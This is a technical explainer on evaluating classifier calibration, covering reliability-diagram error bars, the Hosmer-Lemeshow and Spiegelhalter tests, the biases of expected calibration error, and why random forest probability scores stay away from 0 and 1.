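These ranges, called consistency bars, sit around the diagonal. If every case in the top bin of the example had a score of 0.88, a calibrated classifier would give between 81 and 94 positives in at least 95% of repeats. The observed 96 is outside this range, and such a classifier would give 96 or more only about 0.5% of the time. The method works with any binning scheme. Bröcker and Smith also plot the same information on probability paper, whose stretched scale makes it easier to see how unlikely each point is.

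Dimitriadis and colleagues extended the idea to their CORP diagram, whose bins depend on the outcomes, so a bin-by-bin formula would be wrong. They simulate consistency bands around the diagonal by drawing outcomes with the original scores as probabilities, and confidence bands around the estimated curve in the same way but with the recalibrated scores. In their simulations, 90% bands of both kinds had about the right coverage or slightly more. Halving the width of the bands takes about eight times as much data when scores are continuous, compared with four times when the classifier has only a few distinct scores.

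### A chi-squared test of all the bins

Single bars don't settle whether the curve as a whole departs from the diagonal. If the classifier is calibrated and the bins are reasonably full, each gap divided by its spread behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum of M such squares follows a chi-squared distribution with M degrees of freedom, whose average is M. In the example,

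4.9 + 6.1 + 0.2 + 7.1 + 6.1 = 24.4.

For a calibrated classifier, the total would average 5 and would reach 24.4 or more with probability about 0.0002, so chance is a poor explanation for this curve. Poisson bars would have lowered the total to 15.7 (p about 0.008), with 13.0 of it from the two lowest bins.

The same calculation is the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, long standard in medical statistics, written in terms of counts. With Oₘ observed positives, Eₘ expected positives (the sum of the scores) and Nₘ cases in bin m,

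HL = Σ (Oₘ − Eₘ)² / [Eₘ(1 − Eₘ/Nₘ)].

Textbooks usually compare HL with a chi-squared distribution on M − 2 degrees of freedom, not M. That is right for a logistic regression checked on its own training data. Fitting the regression makes the predicted and observed totals agree, and it also makes the errors sum to zero when weighted by the fitted log-odds. A calibration intercept and slope estimated on those same cases would come out at exactly 0 and 1. The gaps can no longer show an overall shift or a simple stretch, so about two of their M degrees of freedom are gone. (Hosmer and Lemeshow settled on two from simulations.)

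On held-out data the gaps need not balance, so the test should use all M degrees of freedom. Fan and colleagues remark that analysts often overlook this, although their own package uses M − 2 unless the user changes it. With five bins, using M − 2 makes a nominal 5% test reject about 17% of perfectly calibrated classifiers. In the example, it would change the p-value from 0.0002 to 0.00002. The mistake matters less when the statistic is small. In a software check by Calzone, a value of 6.30 gives p = 0.97 on 15 degrees of freedom and 0.93 on 13. Neither M nor M − 2 is correct for a random forest's scores on its own training cases, so its test should always use held-out cases.

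The result also depends on the bins. Merging the three middle bins of the example, where the errors cancel, lowers the statistic to 11.0 on 3 degrees of freedom and raises the p-value to 0.012. With one bin for all 1,000 cases, the p-value is 0.87. Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic shares the instability of binned diagrams, even in large datasets. *Goodness-of-fit*, a section of an online statistics textbook, warns that software can fail if the classifier has too few distinct scores to fill the default ten bins.

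### Spiegelhalter's test, which needs no bins

The statistician David Spiegelhalter proposed a test in 1986 that uses the individual scores. It starts from the Brier score. A calibrated classifier's Brier score should be close to the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the value that its own scores imply. Because each outcome yᵢ is 0 or 1, the difference simplifies to

Brier score − expected value = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ).

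Dividing by the standard deviation of this difference gives

Z = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √[Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)],

which is approximately standard normal if the classifier is calibrated. (Calzone's documentation leaves out the square root in its last formula, so anyone copying it should put it back.)

If every case in the example has its bin's mean score, the scores imply a Brier score of 0.151, with a standard deviation of 0.0062. The actual value is 0.122, so Z = −4.6. A negative Z means that the classifier did better than its scores implied, as underconfident classifiers do, while overconfidence makes Z positive. The p-value is about 4 in a million, compared with 0.0002 from the chi-squared test. It is smaller because the chi-squared test detects departures of any shape, while Spiegelhalter's is sensitive mainly to scores that are too close to 0.5 or too far from it, and the example's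 scores are too close.

The test can miss miscalibration because the factor (1 − 2pᵢ) changes sign at 0.5. If every score is too low, the errors below 0.5 push Z up and those above 0.5 push it down, and the two can cancel. A classifier that gives every case 0.5 has a Brier score of exactly 0.25 whatever the outcomes, so the test can't detect anything, even if 90% of the cases are positive. Calzone's *Spiegelhalter's Z-test* lists a shift in the rate of positives as a weakness of the test. In its simulation of 10,000 datasets of 1,000 calibrated cases each, the test falsely rejected 4.9% at the 5% level.

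Spiegelhalter's Z is still used. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) reports it alongside the Brier score and log loss for 21 classifiers. There are also other alternatives to Hosmer-Lemeshow. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared about 30 tests in simulations of logistic regression with continuous features. Five combined high power with a correct false-alarm rate, including the GiViTI calibration test, which fits a smooth calibration curve. Ebrahim still advises inspecting the calibration plot as well, because formal tests often missed faults that the plot revealed.

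### Where bars and tests mislead

Even when a classifier is perfectly calibrated, about a third of one-sigma bars miss the diagonal by chance. With five bins, the probability that at least one misses is 85%. With ten bins and wider 95% bars, it is still 40%, so a single stray point is weak evidence of miscalibration. The example is convincing because four of the five bins miss by more than two spreads and the misses form a pattern. Noise also inflates the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the gaps, because it produces gaps even where there is no miscalibration.

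A p-value depends on both the size of the error and the size of the test set. Suppose a classifier gives 0.300 to a million cases, and 30.2% of them are positive. The calibrated-model spread is 0.0005, so the gap is more than four spreads wide and any test will reject calibration, although an error of 0.002 would change almost no decisions. With little data, a test can miss a large error. If the example had 100 cases instead of 1,000 and the same gaps, the chi-squared statistic would be 2.4 and the p-value about 0.8, but errors of up to 0.10 would be just as harmful. A high p-value on a small test set is not evidence of calibration. A report should give the gaps and their bars with every p-value, since they show how large the error could be.

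All of these formulas also assume that the cases are independent. Suppose the 1,000 cases are five scans from each of 200 patients, each patient's scans all fall in the same bin, and the errors on any two scans from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of each frequency is then 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large, so the error bars should be 1.7 times as wide. The chi-squared statistic should be divided by 3, which gives 8.1 and a p-value of 0.15. The data are then compatible with a calibrated classifier, although the uncorrected test seemed to give overwhelming evidence against one.

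Forecasts for consecutive hours or days raise the same difficulty. Pinson, McSharry and Madsen (2010), in *Reliability diagrams for non-parametric density forecasts of continuous variables*, showed by simulation that consistency bars built for independent cases are too short when the data are correlated over time. Coverage improved significantly when they replaced the simulated outcomes with artificial series that keep the correlation. They studied forecasts of whole distributions, such as the distribution of tomorrow's wind speed, and said that independence may be acceptable for yes-or-no events, because the cases in any one bin tend to be scattered over the test period. This reasoning doesn't apply to repeated scans of one patient, which tend to get similar scores and land in the same bin. For such data, the evaluator can compute bars around the observed frequencies by resampling whole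 patients instead of single scans, which keeps each patient's correlated errors together.

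## Expected calibration error and how binning distorts it

A reliability diagram shows one gap per bin, but someone comparing twenty classifiers usually wants one number for each. The most common choice is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the size of the gaps and weights each bin by its number of cases:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |fₘ − pₘ|.

Here bin m holds nₘ of the n cases, fₘ is its observed frequency and pₘ its mean score. For the five-bin example,

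0.4 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.054,

so the scores are off by about five percentage points on average. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap, which is 0.10 in the example. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, point out that MCE reflects only the worst case, while ECE counts each region of scores according to how many cases it holds. MCE is therefore easily dominated by a nearly empty bin. If a calibrated classifier gives 0.5 to the only two cases in a bin, the gap will be 0.5 half the time.

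Some researchers square the gaps, average them and take the square root, which gives large gaps more influence. The example's error is then 0.062 instead of 0.054, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which version each used.

Any average also hides how the errors are spread. *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021) proposes a validity plot, which shows, for every ε, the share of cases whose gap is at most ε. In the example, 15% of cases have a gap of at most 0.02, 55% of at most 0.03, 85% of at most 0.08 and all of them of at most 0.10. The area above this curve equals the ECE.

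If a classifier has only a few distinct scores, ECE needs no binning. Gupta and Ramdas describe one that scores 90% of cases at 0.2 and the rest at 0.8, where the true frequencies are 0.3 and 0.6. Its true calibration error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.11. With continuous scores, the binned ECE is only an estimate of the true error and can be too high or too low.

### Noise pushes ECE up

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated. The gap in each bin is then pure chance, roughly normal with mean 0 and standard error σ = √(p(1 − p)/nₘ), the calibrated-model spread used for the error bars. Positive and negative gaps would cancel in a plain average, but ECE takes their absolute values. For a standard normal variable Z with density φ,

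E|Z| = 2 ∫₀^∞ z φ(z) dz = 2φ(0) = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80,

so a calibrated classifier has an expected gap of about 0.80σ in every bin. In the example, the weighted average of the five standard errors is 0.027, which gives an expected ECE of 0.021, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. The observed 0.054 is far above this range, in agreement with the chi-squared test.

If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are B bins, the expected ECE of a calibrated classifier is approximately

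0.31 × √(B / n).

For a perfectly calibrated classifier with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected ECE with 15 bins is 0.038 for 1,000 cases and 0.012 for 10,000. With 50 bins and 1,000 cases it is 0.070, which is larger than the example's ECE. These values would be lower if most scores were close to 0 or 1, because outcomes vary less there.

It would be wrong to subtract 0.021 from the example's 0.054, because the upward bias shrinks as the real gaps grow. If the true gap in a bin is δ, the expected size of the observed gap is

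σ √(2/π) exp(−δ²/2σ²) + δ (1 − 2Φ(−δ/σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The excess over δ is 0.80σ when δ = 0, 0.17σ when δ = σ and only 0.02σ when δ = 2σ. If the true gaps in the example were equal to the observed ones, the expected ECE would be 0.057, an excess of just 0.003.

Noise therefore inflates the ECE of well-calibrated classifiers more than that of poorly calibrated ones. Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, prove a version of this using an approximation to the expected ECE. The approximation falls as the test set grows, and it falls fastest when the true calibration error is small.

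This distorts comparisons of a classifier before and after correction. Suppose every score is off by 0.05, and a correction removes the error completely. With 1,000 evenly spread test cases and 15 bins, the expected ECE is about 0.06 before the correction and 0.04 after it, so the measured improvement is about 0.02 instead of 0.05. Gruber and Buettner found that the common estimators could substantially over- or underestimate the effect of recalibration, depending on test set size.

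### Cancellation inside a bin pushes ECE down

Pooling different scores in one bin creates the opposite bias. Suppose a bin from 0.6 to 0.8 contains equally many cases scored 0.65 and 0.75. Of the cases scored 0.65, 85% are positive, and of those scored 0.75, only 55% are. Both the mean score and the overall frequency are 0.70, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every score in it is off by 0.20. More data would not reveal the error, because the observed frequency would converge to 0.70.

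Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data the binned error never exceeds the true error. They also show that for any fixed set of bins, some distribution of cases gives a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49.

The mergers that made the five-bin example look better on the diagram also lower its ECE. Merging the three middle bins reduces it from 0.054 to 0.022, and merging all five reduces it to 0.002.

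Kumar and colleagues looked for cancellation in VGG16, an image classifier that correctly classifies 64.3% of ImageNet photographs. They recalibrated its top-class scores on 20,000 photographs, used 5,000 more to set equal-count bins, and measured the error on another 25,000. The root-mean-square error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. Finer bins also add noise, so only the part of such a rise that exceeds the noise is evidence of cancellation.

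The best number of bins balances the two biases, and it depends on the sample size and on the unknown calibration curve.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias in simulations where they knew the true calibration error. For each of ten image classifiers, they fitted a smooth distribution to the top-class scores and a smooth curve to the calibration, then drew artificial test sets from the fits. The standard ECE with 15 equal-width bins was most biased for perfectly calibrated models, as the formula above predicts. The number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size.

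They also tested how reliably ECE detects miscalibration when the false-alarm rate is 5%. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Posocco and Bonnefoy trained four types of model on 45 synthetic distributions, computed nearly exact errors from two million cases, and then estimated those errors from test sets of 30 to 500 cases. They advise against evaluating calibration on the smallest sets with any estimator. Above 300 cases, many of the estimators performed about equally well.

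The choice of measure also changes which model looks best. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, 2019) compared many variants of ECE that differ in their bins, in whether they square the gaps, and in whether they cover all classes or only the top one. They trained ten models with the same architecture on each dataset and ranked them with every variant. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, averaged 0.43 to 0.62 over groups of variants on CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and only 0.11 to 0.35 on MNIST (handwritten digits).

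Nixon and colleagues also ranked recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. The ranking was much more stable with equal-count bins than with equal-width ones.

### Better bins and bias corrections

The simplest fix is to use equal-count bins. Modern image classifiers give most photographs a top-class score near 1, so equal-width bins put nearly all cases into one or two bins. *Understanding Model Calibration*, an introduction from 2025, notes that these few bins then get all the weight in the ECE. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, equal-count bins had less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator on all three image collections. The advantage was smaller on ImageNet, where the scores are less bunched.

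The evaluator must still choose how many bins to use. Roelofs and colleagues propose a "monotonic sweep", which increases the number of equal-count bins one at a time and stops just before the observed frequencies no longer rise with the score. When they used it to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten image classifiers, it picked the method with the lowest estimated true error in seven cases, compared with three for standard ECE. Like the CORP diagram, the sweep has the weakness of treating any dip in the calibration curve as noise.

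*On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2022) gives a different rule for choosing the number of bins. It proves that computing ECE is equivalent to fitting a correction to the test data. The correction shifts all the scores in a bin by the same amount, and ECE is the average size of the shifts. Using too many bins therefore overfits the test data. Cross-validation can choose the number of bins by fitting the shifts on part of the test set and picking the number whose corrected scores best predict the outcomes in the rest.

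The noise can also be subtracted directly if the gaps are squared. The squared gap in a bin is too large on average by exactly the variance of the observed frequency. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend an estimator from meteorology:

debiased squared error = Σ (nₘ / n) × [(fₘ − pₘ)² − fₘ(1 − fₘ)/(nₘ − 1)].

In the example, this lowers the root-mean-square error from 0.062 to 0.056. The middle bin contributes a negative amount because its gap of 0.02 is smaller than chance would typically produce. The number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows with B for the usual estimator but only with √B for the debiased one, because the remaining errors partly cancel across bins. The correction does not address cancellation within a bin.

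Roelofs and colleagues found that both the sweep and the debiased estimator did better than standard ECE. The sweep had about 30% less bias than the debiased estimator on realistic, miscalibrated models, but the debiased estimator was better on perfectly calibrated ones.

### Smoothing instead of binning

ECE can also change sharply depending on where the bin edges fall. Suppose half of all cases score 0.49 and are all positive, and the other half score 0.51 and are all negative. A bin edge at 0.50 gives an ECE of 0.51, which is the true calibration error, while a single bin that holds both groups gives 0. Yet changing every score by 0.01, to 0.50, would make the classifier perfectly calibrated.

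Błasiok and colleagues therefore measure miscalibration by the distance to the nearest calibrated set of scores, which is small in this example. SmoothECE, by Błasiok and Nakkiran, tracks that distance. It reduces their kernel-smoothed reliability diagram to a single number and chooses the width of the averaging window automatically. It measures something different from the true calibration error, so a SmoothECE and a binned ECE are not interchangeable. Berta and colleagues add that such estimators require a lot of computation for a benchmark as large as CalArena and may favour smooth correction methods.

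### Turning the estimate into a classification problem

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the true calibration error without bins. Their method requires only a guess, for each case, of whether its score is too low or too high. Let d be +1 if the guess is "too low" and −1 if it is "too high". The estimate is the average over the test cases of

d × (y − p),

where y is the outcome and p the score.

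Among cases with score p, the average of y − p is the true frequency minus p. Multiplying this difference by d, its guessed sign, gives the size of the gap if the guess is right and minus that size if it is wrong. If every guess is right, the overall average is the true calibration error. Otherwise, the estimate falls short by twice the sum of the gaps whose sign was guessed wrong, each weighted by its share of all cases.

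Estimating the error thus reduces to classifying each score as too low or too high, which is easier than estimating the true frequency at every score. Wrong guesses are most likely where the gap between the score and the true frequency is small, and there they have little effect on the estimate.

The guesses come from a recalibration function. If it moves a score up, the guess is "too low". To avoid overfitting, the method splits the test cases into five parts, fits the function on four of them and computes the average on the fifth, and then repeats this for each part. The outcomes in the fifth part had no influence on the guesses, so chance gaps no longer count as positive. For a perfectly calibrated classifier the expected average is zero, and in general the estimate is, on average, no higher than the true error. (The benchmark below reports negative estimates as zero.)

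In the five-bin example, if the guesses come from the same cases as the average, the estimate is 0.054, the ordinary ECE. If they came from other cases and were wrong for the middle bin, where the gap is only 0.02, the estimate would be 0.048.

The method can also separate overconfidence from underconfidence, using 0.5 as the neutral point. Underconfidence accounts for 0.051 of the example's 0.054 error. The remaining 0.003 comes from the middle bin, which lies on both sides of 0.5.

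To test V-ECE, Berta, Braun and colleagues took the predictions of eight models on each of 22 real two-class datasets. They fitted a calibration curve to each of the 176 sets of predictions and drew new outcomes from it, so they knew the true calibration error, which had a median of 0.012. They then compared 17 estimators on test sets of 915 to 10,177 cases. Most of the estimators that fit and evaluate on the same cases overestimated the true error in 69% to 98% of trials, whereas the versions of V-ECE did so in 13% to 34%.

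The gain in accuracy was modest in this setting. For the average absolute gap, the default V-ECE was statistically tied with plain ECE using 15 equal-count bins, and a version based on beta calibration, a three-parameter correction curve, was slightly better than both. The default typically recovered 84% of the true error. For the average squared gap, it was the most accurate of the 17 estimators or tied for it, but it typically recovered only 37% of the true error, because estimating squared gaps requires the size of each correction as well as its direction. Estimators that reuse the test cases were better at ranking the eight models for a dataset by absolute gap. V-ECE had a much clearer lead on problems with three or more classes, where bins work poorly.

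These results depend on the fitted curves resembling real miscalibration, and many of the two-class models were already well calibrated. For two classes, it is still reasonable, and much simpler, to report equal-count ECE next to the ECE expected from a calibrated model.

### Why ECE cannot rank models by itself

Even a perfect estimate of calibration error would be a poor way to choose a model, because the constant predictor can score zero. This happens in real benchmarks. Manokhin and Grønhaug included a baseline that gives every case the average rate of positives. They ranked it with the other 20 models on a binned measure called the global Estimated Calibration Index (ECI). It divides each bin's gap by the largest gap possible at that mean score, averages the results over cases and subtracts the average from 1, so that 1 is perfect. (The five-bin example scores 0.93.)

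The constant baseline had the best average rank of all 21 models, 3.16. On log loss, it was near the bottom, ahead only of models such as naive Bayes and k-nearest neighbours, while the best model, TabICL, had an average rank of 2.52.

ECE can also overstate the benefit of correction methods that use binning themselves. Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin, so it reduces almost exactly the quantity that ECE measures. When Nixon and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier, the top-class ECE fell by 78%, from 0.067 to 0.015. When they computed the error separately for each class, it fell by only 19%, from 0.224 to 0.181. Berta and colleagues saw a similar pattern in CalArena, where binning methods did well on 15-bin ECE but often made the Brier score worse. They report ECE as a diagnostic and don't rank methods by it.

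### Measuring the change in a proper score

CalArena ranks correction methods by Post-Hoc Improvement. This is the average loss before the correction minus the average loss after it, measured on the same test cases. The loss must be a proper scoring rule, and the main version uses the Brier score. A positive value means the correction helped.

A correction sees only the score, so it must treat all cases with the same score alike and can't separate the positives from the negatives among them. The grouping loss therefore stays the same if the correction keeps different scores different, and it may rise if the correction merges them. Any drop in the expected loss must come from better calibration. (AUROC doesn't obey this rule. Reversing the scores of a classifier that ranks cases backwards raises its AUROC, but the scores contain no more information than before.)

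The five-bin example shows the difference between the two measures. Suppose each case has its bin's mean score, and compare two corrections:

| Output | ECE | Brier score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.054 | 0.1224 | |
| Observed frequency of the bin | 0 | 0.1186 | +0.0038 |
| Average rate, 0.358, for every case | 0 | 0.2298 | −0.1074 |

ECE can't distinguish the two corrections, but the Brier score shows that one helps slightly and the other makes the classifier useless. The 0.0038 improvement in Brier score is the square of the root-mean-square error of 0.062, as expected when distinct scores stay distinct. Both corrections use the test outcomes, so the gain on new cases would be a little smaller.

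Gruber and Buettner had already recommended using the change in a proper score for this purpose. In their experiments, the common calibration estimators gave different answers at different test-set sizes, while a measure based on the Brier score reliably estimated the improvement from recalibration at every size. An average loss needs no bins, and noise does not bias it upward, although it still varies from one test set to another.

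Post-Hoc Improvement doesn't show how much miscalibration remains. A value near zero may mean that the original scores were already good, that the correction failed, or that better calibration and lost discrimination cancelled out. It also doesn't show where the errors are or whether the scores are too extreme or not extreme enough. A badly miscalibrated classifier has more room to improve, so a larger improvement doesn't mean a classifier is better. The total Brier score or log loss on the same cases shows which classifier is better, and a reliability diagram with error bars shows which scores are still wrong.

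## How decision trees and random forests produce probabilities, and where the errors enter

The errors of a random forest start in its individual decision trees.

### One tree

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a patient is over 60, until each case reaches a leaf. If n training cases reached a leaf and k of them were positive, the tree gives every new case that lands there the score k/n, called the leaf frequency.

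The training algorithm chooses the tests one at a time. At each node it tries many cuts on many features and keeps the one that makes the two resulting groups purest, meaning closest to all positive or all negative. A common measure is the Gini impurity,

n₁p₁(1 − p₁) + n₂p₂(1 − p₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and p₁ and p₂ their shares of positives. Lower is better. Suppose a node holds ten cases, five of them positive. A cut into two groups of five, with four positives in one and one in the other, has an impurity of 1.6. A cut that isolates four positives and leaves six cases with one positive has an impurity of 0.83, so the algorithm prefers it. New cases that land in the group of four will score 1, on the evidence of four cases.

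With scikit-learn's default settings, a tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, so its only scores are 0 and 1. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001), as summarised by Shaker and Hüllermeier, found that the search for purity biases such scores towards 0 and 1 and that small leaves make them noisy.

The bias appears even when the features carry no information. Suppose 30% of all cases are positive. Four cases picked at random will include no positives 24% of the time, and the algorithm searches for groups like these. If it splits until every leaf is pure, about 30% of new cases will score 1 and the rest 0, but 30% of the cases at each score will be positive.

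Leaf frequencies would still be noisy if the algorithm ignored the labels when it formed the leaves. With a true frequency of 0.3, the leaf frequency has a standard deviation of 0.23 in a leaf of four cases and 0.05 in a leaf of 100. In the eight-point example that Shaker and Hüllermeier use for the loss decomposition, splitting to purity raises the expected loss to about 0.75, compared with 0.50 for a tree with no splits.

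### The Laplace correction

One remedy adds an imaginary positive case and an imaginary negative case to every leaf:

corrected score = (k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the best estimate of the leaf's true frequency, in the sense of squared error, if every frequency between 0 and 1 was equally plausible before anyone saw the data. The correction shrinks as the leaf grows:

| Positives in leaf | Leaf frequency | Corrected score |
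|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 40 of 40 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 12 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

It also breaks ties between pure leaves. A case in the leaf of 40 now ranks above a case in the leaf of one, which helps discrimination.

The correction pulls every score towards 0.5, which is the wrong target when positives are rare. If 2% of transactions are fraudulent, a leaf with four transactions and no fraud scores 0.17. The m-estimate, (k + mr) / (n + m), instead pulls scores towards the overall positive rate r. With r = 0.02 and m = 2, the same leaf scores 0.007.

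A correction that suits one tree can be too strong for a forest. If every leaf holds a single case, each tree can output only 1/3 or 2/3, so the forest's average stays within that range even when all the trees agree. In earlier work, Henrik Boström found that both corrections could make forests worse, while Shaker and Hüllermeier found improvements in log loss and expected calibration error. An alternative to correction is Zadrozny and Elkan's "curtailment", which requires a minimum number of training cases in any leaf that supplies a probability.

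### From trees to a forest

The forest algorithm, as *Understanding overfitting in random forest for probability estimation* sets it out, has four steps:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample for each tree, by picking as many cases as the training set holds, with replacement. Each sample contains about 63% of the distinct cases, some of them more than once.
2. Grow a tree on each sample. At every node, pick mtry features at random and use the best split among those features only.
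3. Stop when a further split would leave a group smaller than a chosen minimum size.
4. Send a new case down every tree and combine the results.

The random choices in steps 1 and 2 make the trees differ, so their errors partly cancel. A typical mtry for classification is the square root of the number of features.

Step 4 can either average the leaf frequencies or round each one to 0 or 1 and report the share of trees that vote positive. If five trees have leaf frequencies of 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.6, the average is 0.58, but the vote share is 0.8 because four of the five trees vote positive.

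If all leaves are pure, voting and averaging leaf frequencies give the same probability. Otherwise, voting pushes the probability toward 0 or 1. If the true probability is 0.7 and each leaf holds a random draw of cases, the average leaf frequency stays near 0.7 at any leaf size. The expected vote share, however, rises from 0.70 with one case per leaf to 0.84 with five and 0.97 with 21, because a larger leaf is more likely to have a majority from the more probable class. *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities* (Olson and Wyner, 2018) describes an extreme case in which the trees are nearly identical, with a single split each, and the forest's vote shares converge to 0 or 1.

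Some researchers therefore recommend regression forests, which treat the outcome as a number and average the leaf values. Olson and Wyner object that comparisons of regression and classification forests confound the type of forest with mtry, the number of features considered at each split. For outcomes of 0 and 1, the squared-error criterion of a regression tree picks the same splits as Gini impurity. But by default, common software considers a third of the features at each split for regression and the square root of their number for classification. When Olson and Wyner gave both kinds of forest the same mtry, their errors were statistically indistinguishable on five of six real datasets.

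The choice between averaging and voting can still matter on a particular problem. In *From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024), Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues predicted credit default and found the regression forest both more accurate and better calibrated than the classification forest. Boström (2008) found the opposite for the Brier score and traced it to averaging, which pulled the scores towards the middle. Both findings can be right, because voting pushes scores outwards, which helps if the averaged scores are too close to the middle and hurts otherwise.

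### Why averages stay away from 0 and 1

Averaging trees can produce scores that are too far from 0 and 1, for a reason that Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana described in 2005. No tree can output less than 0, so when a case's true probability is 0, every error is upward and the errors can't cancel in the average.

Suppose a case has a true probability of 0, and each tree has a 10% chance of wrongly putting it in a pure positive leaf. A forest of ten trees scores exactly 0 only if all ten avoid the mistake, which happens 35% of the time if the mistakes are independent. A forest of 500 trees would practically never score 0. Its score would be close to 0.10, and adding a thousand more trees would only reduce the variation around that value. For a true probability of 1, the same error rate would give a score near 0.90. At 0.5, errors in the two directions can cancel out.

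Averaging doesn't create this error, because a single tree's score for the case also has an expected value of 0.10. That score is 0 nine times in ten and 1 otherwise. Averaging removes the scatter but leaves the bias, so a forest can be underconfident even though each of its trees is overconfident.

Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found the effect strongest in random forests, because restricting the features at each split makes the individual trees noisier. Bagged trees, which use bootstrap samples but consider every feature at every split, were well calibrated on most of their problems. scikit-learn's guide quotes their argument to explain why a forest's scores peak near 0.2 and 0.9 and rarely come close to 0 or 1.

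The argument applies only to probabilities near 0 and 1, and the 10% in the example is an assumption. The source and size of the trees' errors depend on which training cases share a leaf with the new case.

### A forest as a weighted average of nearby labels

A tree's score is the average label of the training cases in one leaf, so a forest's score is a weighted average of training labels:

score(x) = Σ wᵢyᵢ,

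where the weight wᵢ is the average over all trees of 1/(leaf size) if training case i shares a leaf with x, and 0 if it doesn't. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose there are three trees, and x shares its leaf with cases A and B in one tree, with B alone in another, and with B and C in the last. The weights are then 1/6 for A, 2/3 for B and 1/6 for C. If A and C are positive and B is negative, the score is 1/3. (Bootstrap sampling complicates this slightly, because a tree counts a repeated case more than once.)

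Olson and Wyner use this view to compare a forest with kernel regression, which estimates a probability by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases. In kernel regression the analyst chooses what counts as near, whereas in a forest two cases are near if the splits put them in the same leaf in many trees.

Their main simulation has 1,000 training cases with 50 features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true probability depends on only one feature and is 0.3 if that feature is negative and 0.7 otherwise. The scores cluster around these true values with mtry = 30 but are pushed towards 0.5 with mtry = 1. Both forests misclassify 30% of new cases, the lowest error rate any classifier could reach here.

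With mtry = 1, the algorithm picks one feature at random for each split, so it picks the useful one only 2% of the time. If a new case passes through ten splits, there is an 82% chance that none of them uses the useful feature, in which case its leaf will mix training cases from both halves. With mtry = 30, the useful feature is available at 60% of splits. If the algorithm always takes it when available, as in a simplified forest that Olson and Wyner analyse, the chance that none of the ten splits uses it is about 1 in 10,000.

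Now suppose that 62.5% of a new case's weight falls on training cases from its own half and the rest on the other half. If its true probability is 0.7, its expected score is

0.625 × 0.7 + 0.375 × 0.3 = 0.55.

This is badly wrong as a probability but still above 0.5, so the predicted class is right. Error rates are therefore a poor guide for tuning a forest's probabilities. On *splice*, a dataset of DNA sequences, Olson and Wyner found that the error rate was roughly flat for mtry above 4. The root-mean-square gap between score and outcome was about 0.22 at mtry = 4 and kept falling until mtry reached about 30, where it was near 0.1.

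A large mtry is not always better. Olson and Wyner also compared bagged trees, which search all the features, with forests that choose each split's feature and cut point completely at random. They measured root-mean-square error against the known true probabilities, with 500 training cases. On a sparse problem, where only one feature carried signal, the error was 0.181 for the completely random forests and 0.132 for the bagged trees. On a logistic model with three features, it was 0.136 for the completely random forests and 0.184 for the bagged trees. Mixing in dissimilar cases adds little error when most features are useful, and the greater randomness helps by spreading the weight over more labels.

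### Too few neighbours

Scores are also noisy if the weight falls on too few labels. Suppose the neighbours of a case all have the same true probability p, and their labels are independent. Each label then has variance p(1 − p), and if the weights are fixed, the variance of the score is

p(1 − p) × Σ wᵢ².

If k neighbours have equal weight, Σ wᵢ² = 1/k, so 1/Σ wᵢ² is an effective number of neighbours. In the example with A, B and C, this number is 2. With p = 0.3, the variance is 0.21 for one neighbour, 0.021 for ten and 0.001 for 200, so the standard deviations are 0.46, 0.14 and 0.03.

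*Why do Random Forests Work?* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2024) applies this idea to trees and forests. A tree in which every leaf holds one training case predicts the label of a single neighbour. A forest of such trees can do better because different trees may use different neighbours for the same new case. With 500 simulated training cases and fully grown trees, the effective number of neighbours rose with more trees and with lower mtry.

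The formula is only a guide for real forests, where the labels influence the splits and therefore the weights. Curth and colleagues found that the sum of squared weights ranks forests well by variance but is not proportional to it. Proportionality fails, for example, in a pure leaf of four cases, where Σ wᵢ² = 0.25 suggests a quarter of the variance of a single label. The algorithm chose those four cases because their labels agree, so the tree still outputs 0 or 1 and has the variance of one label.

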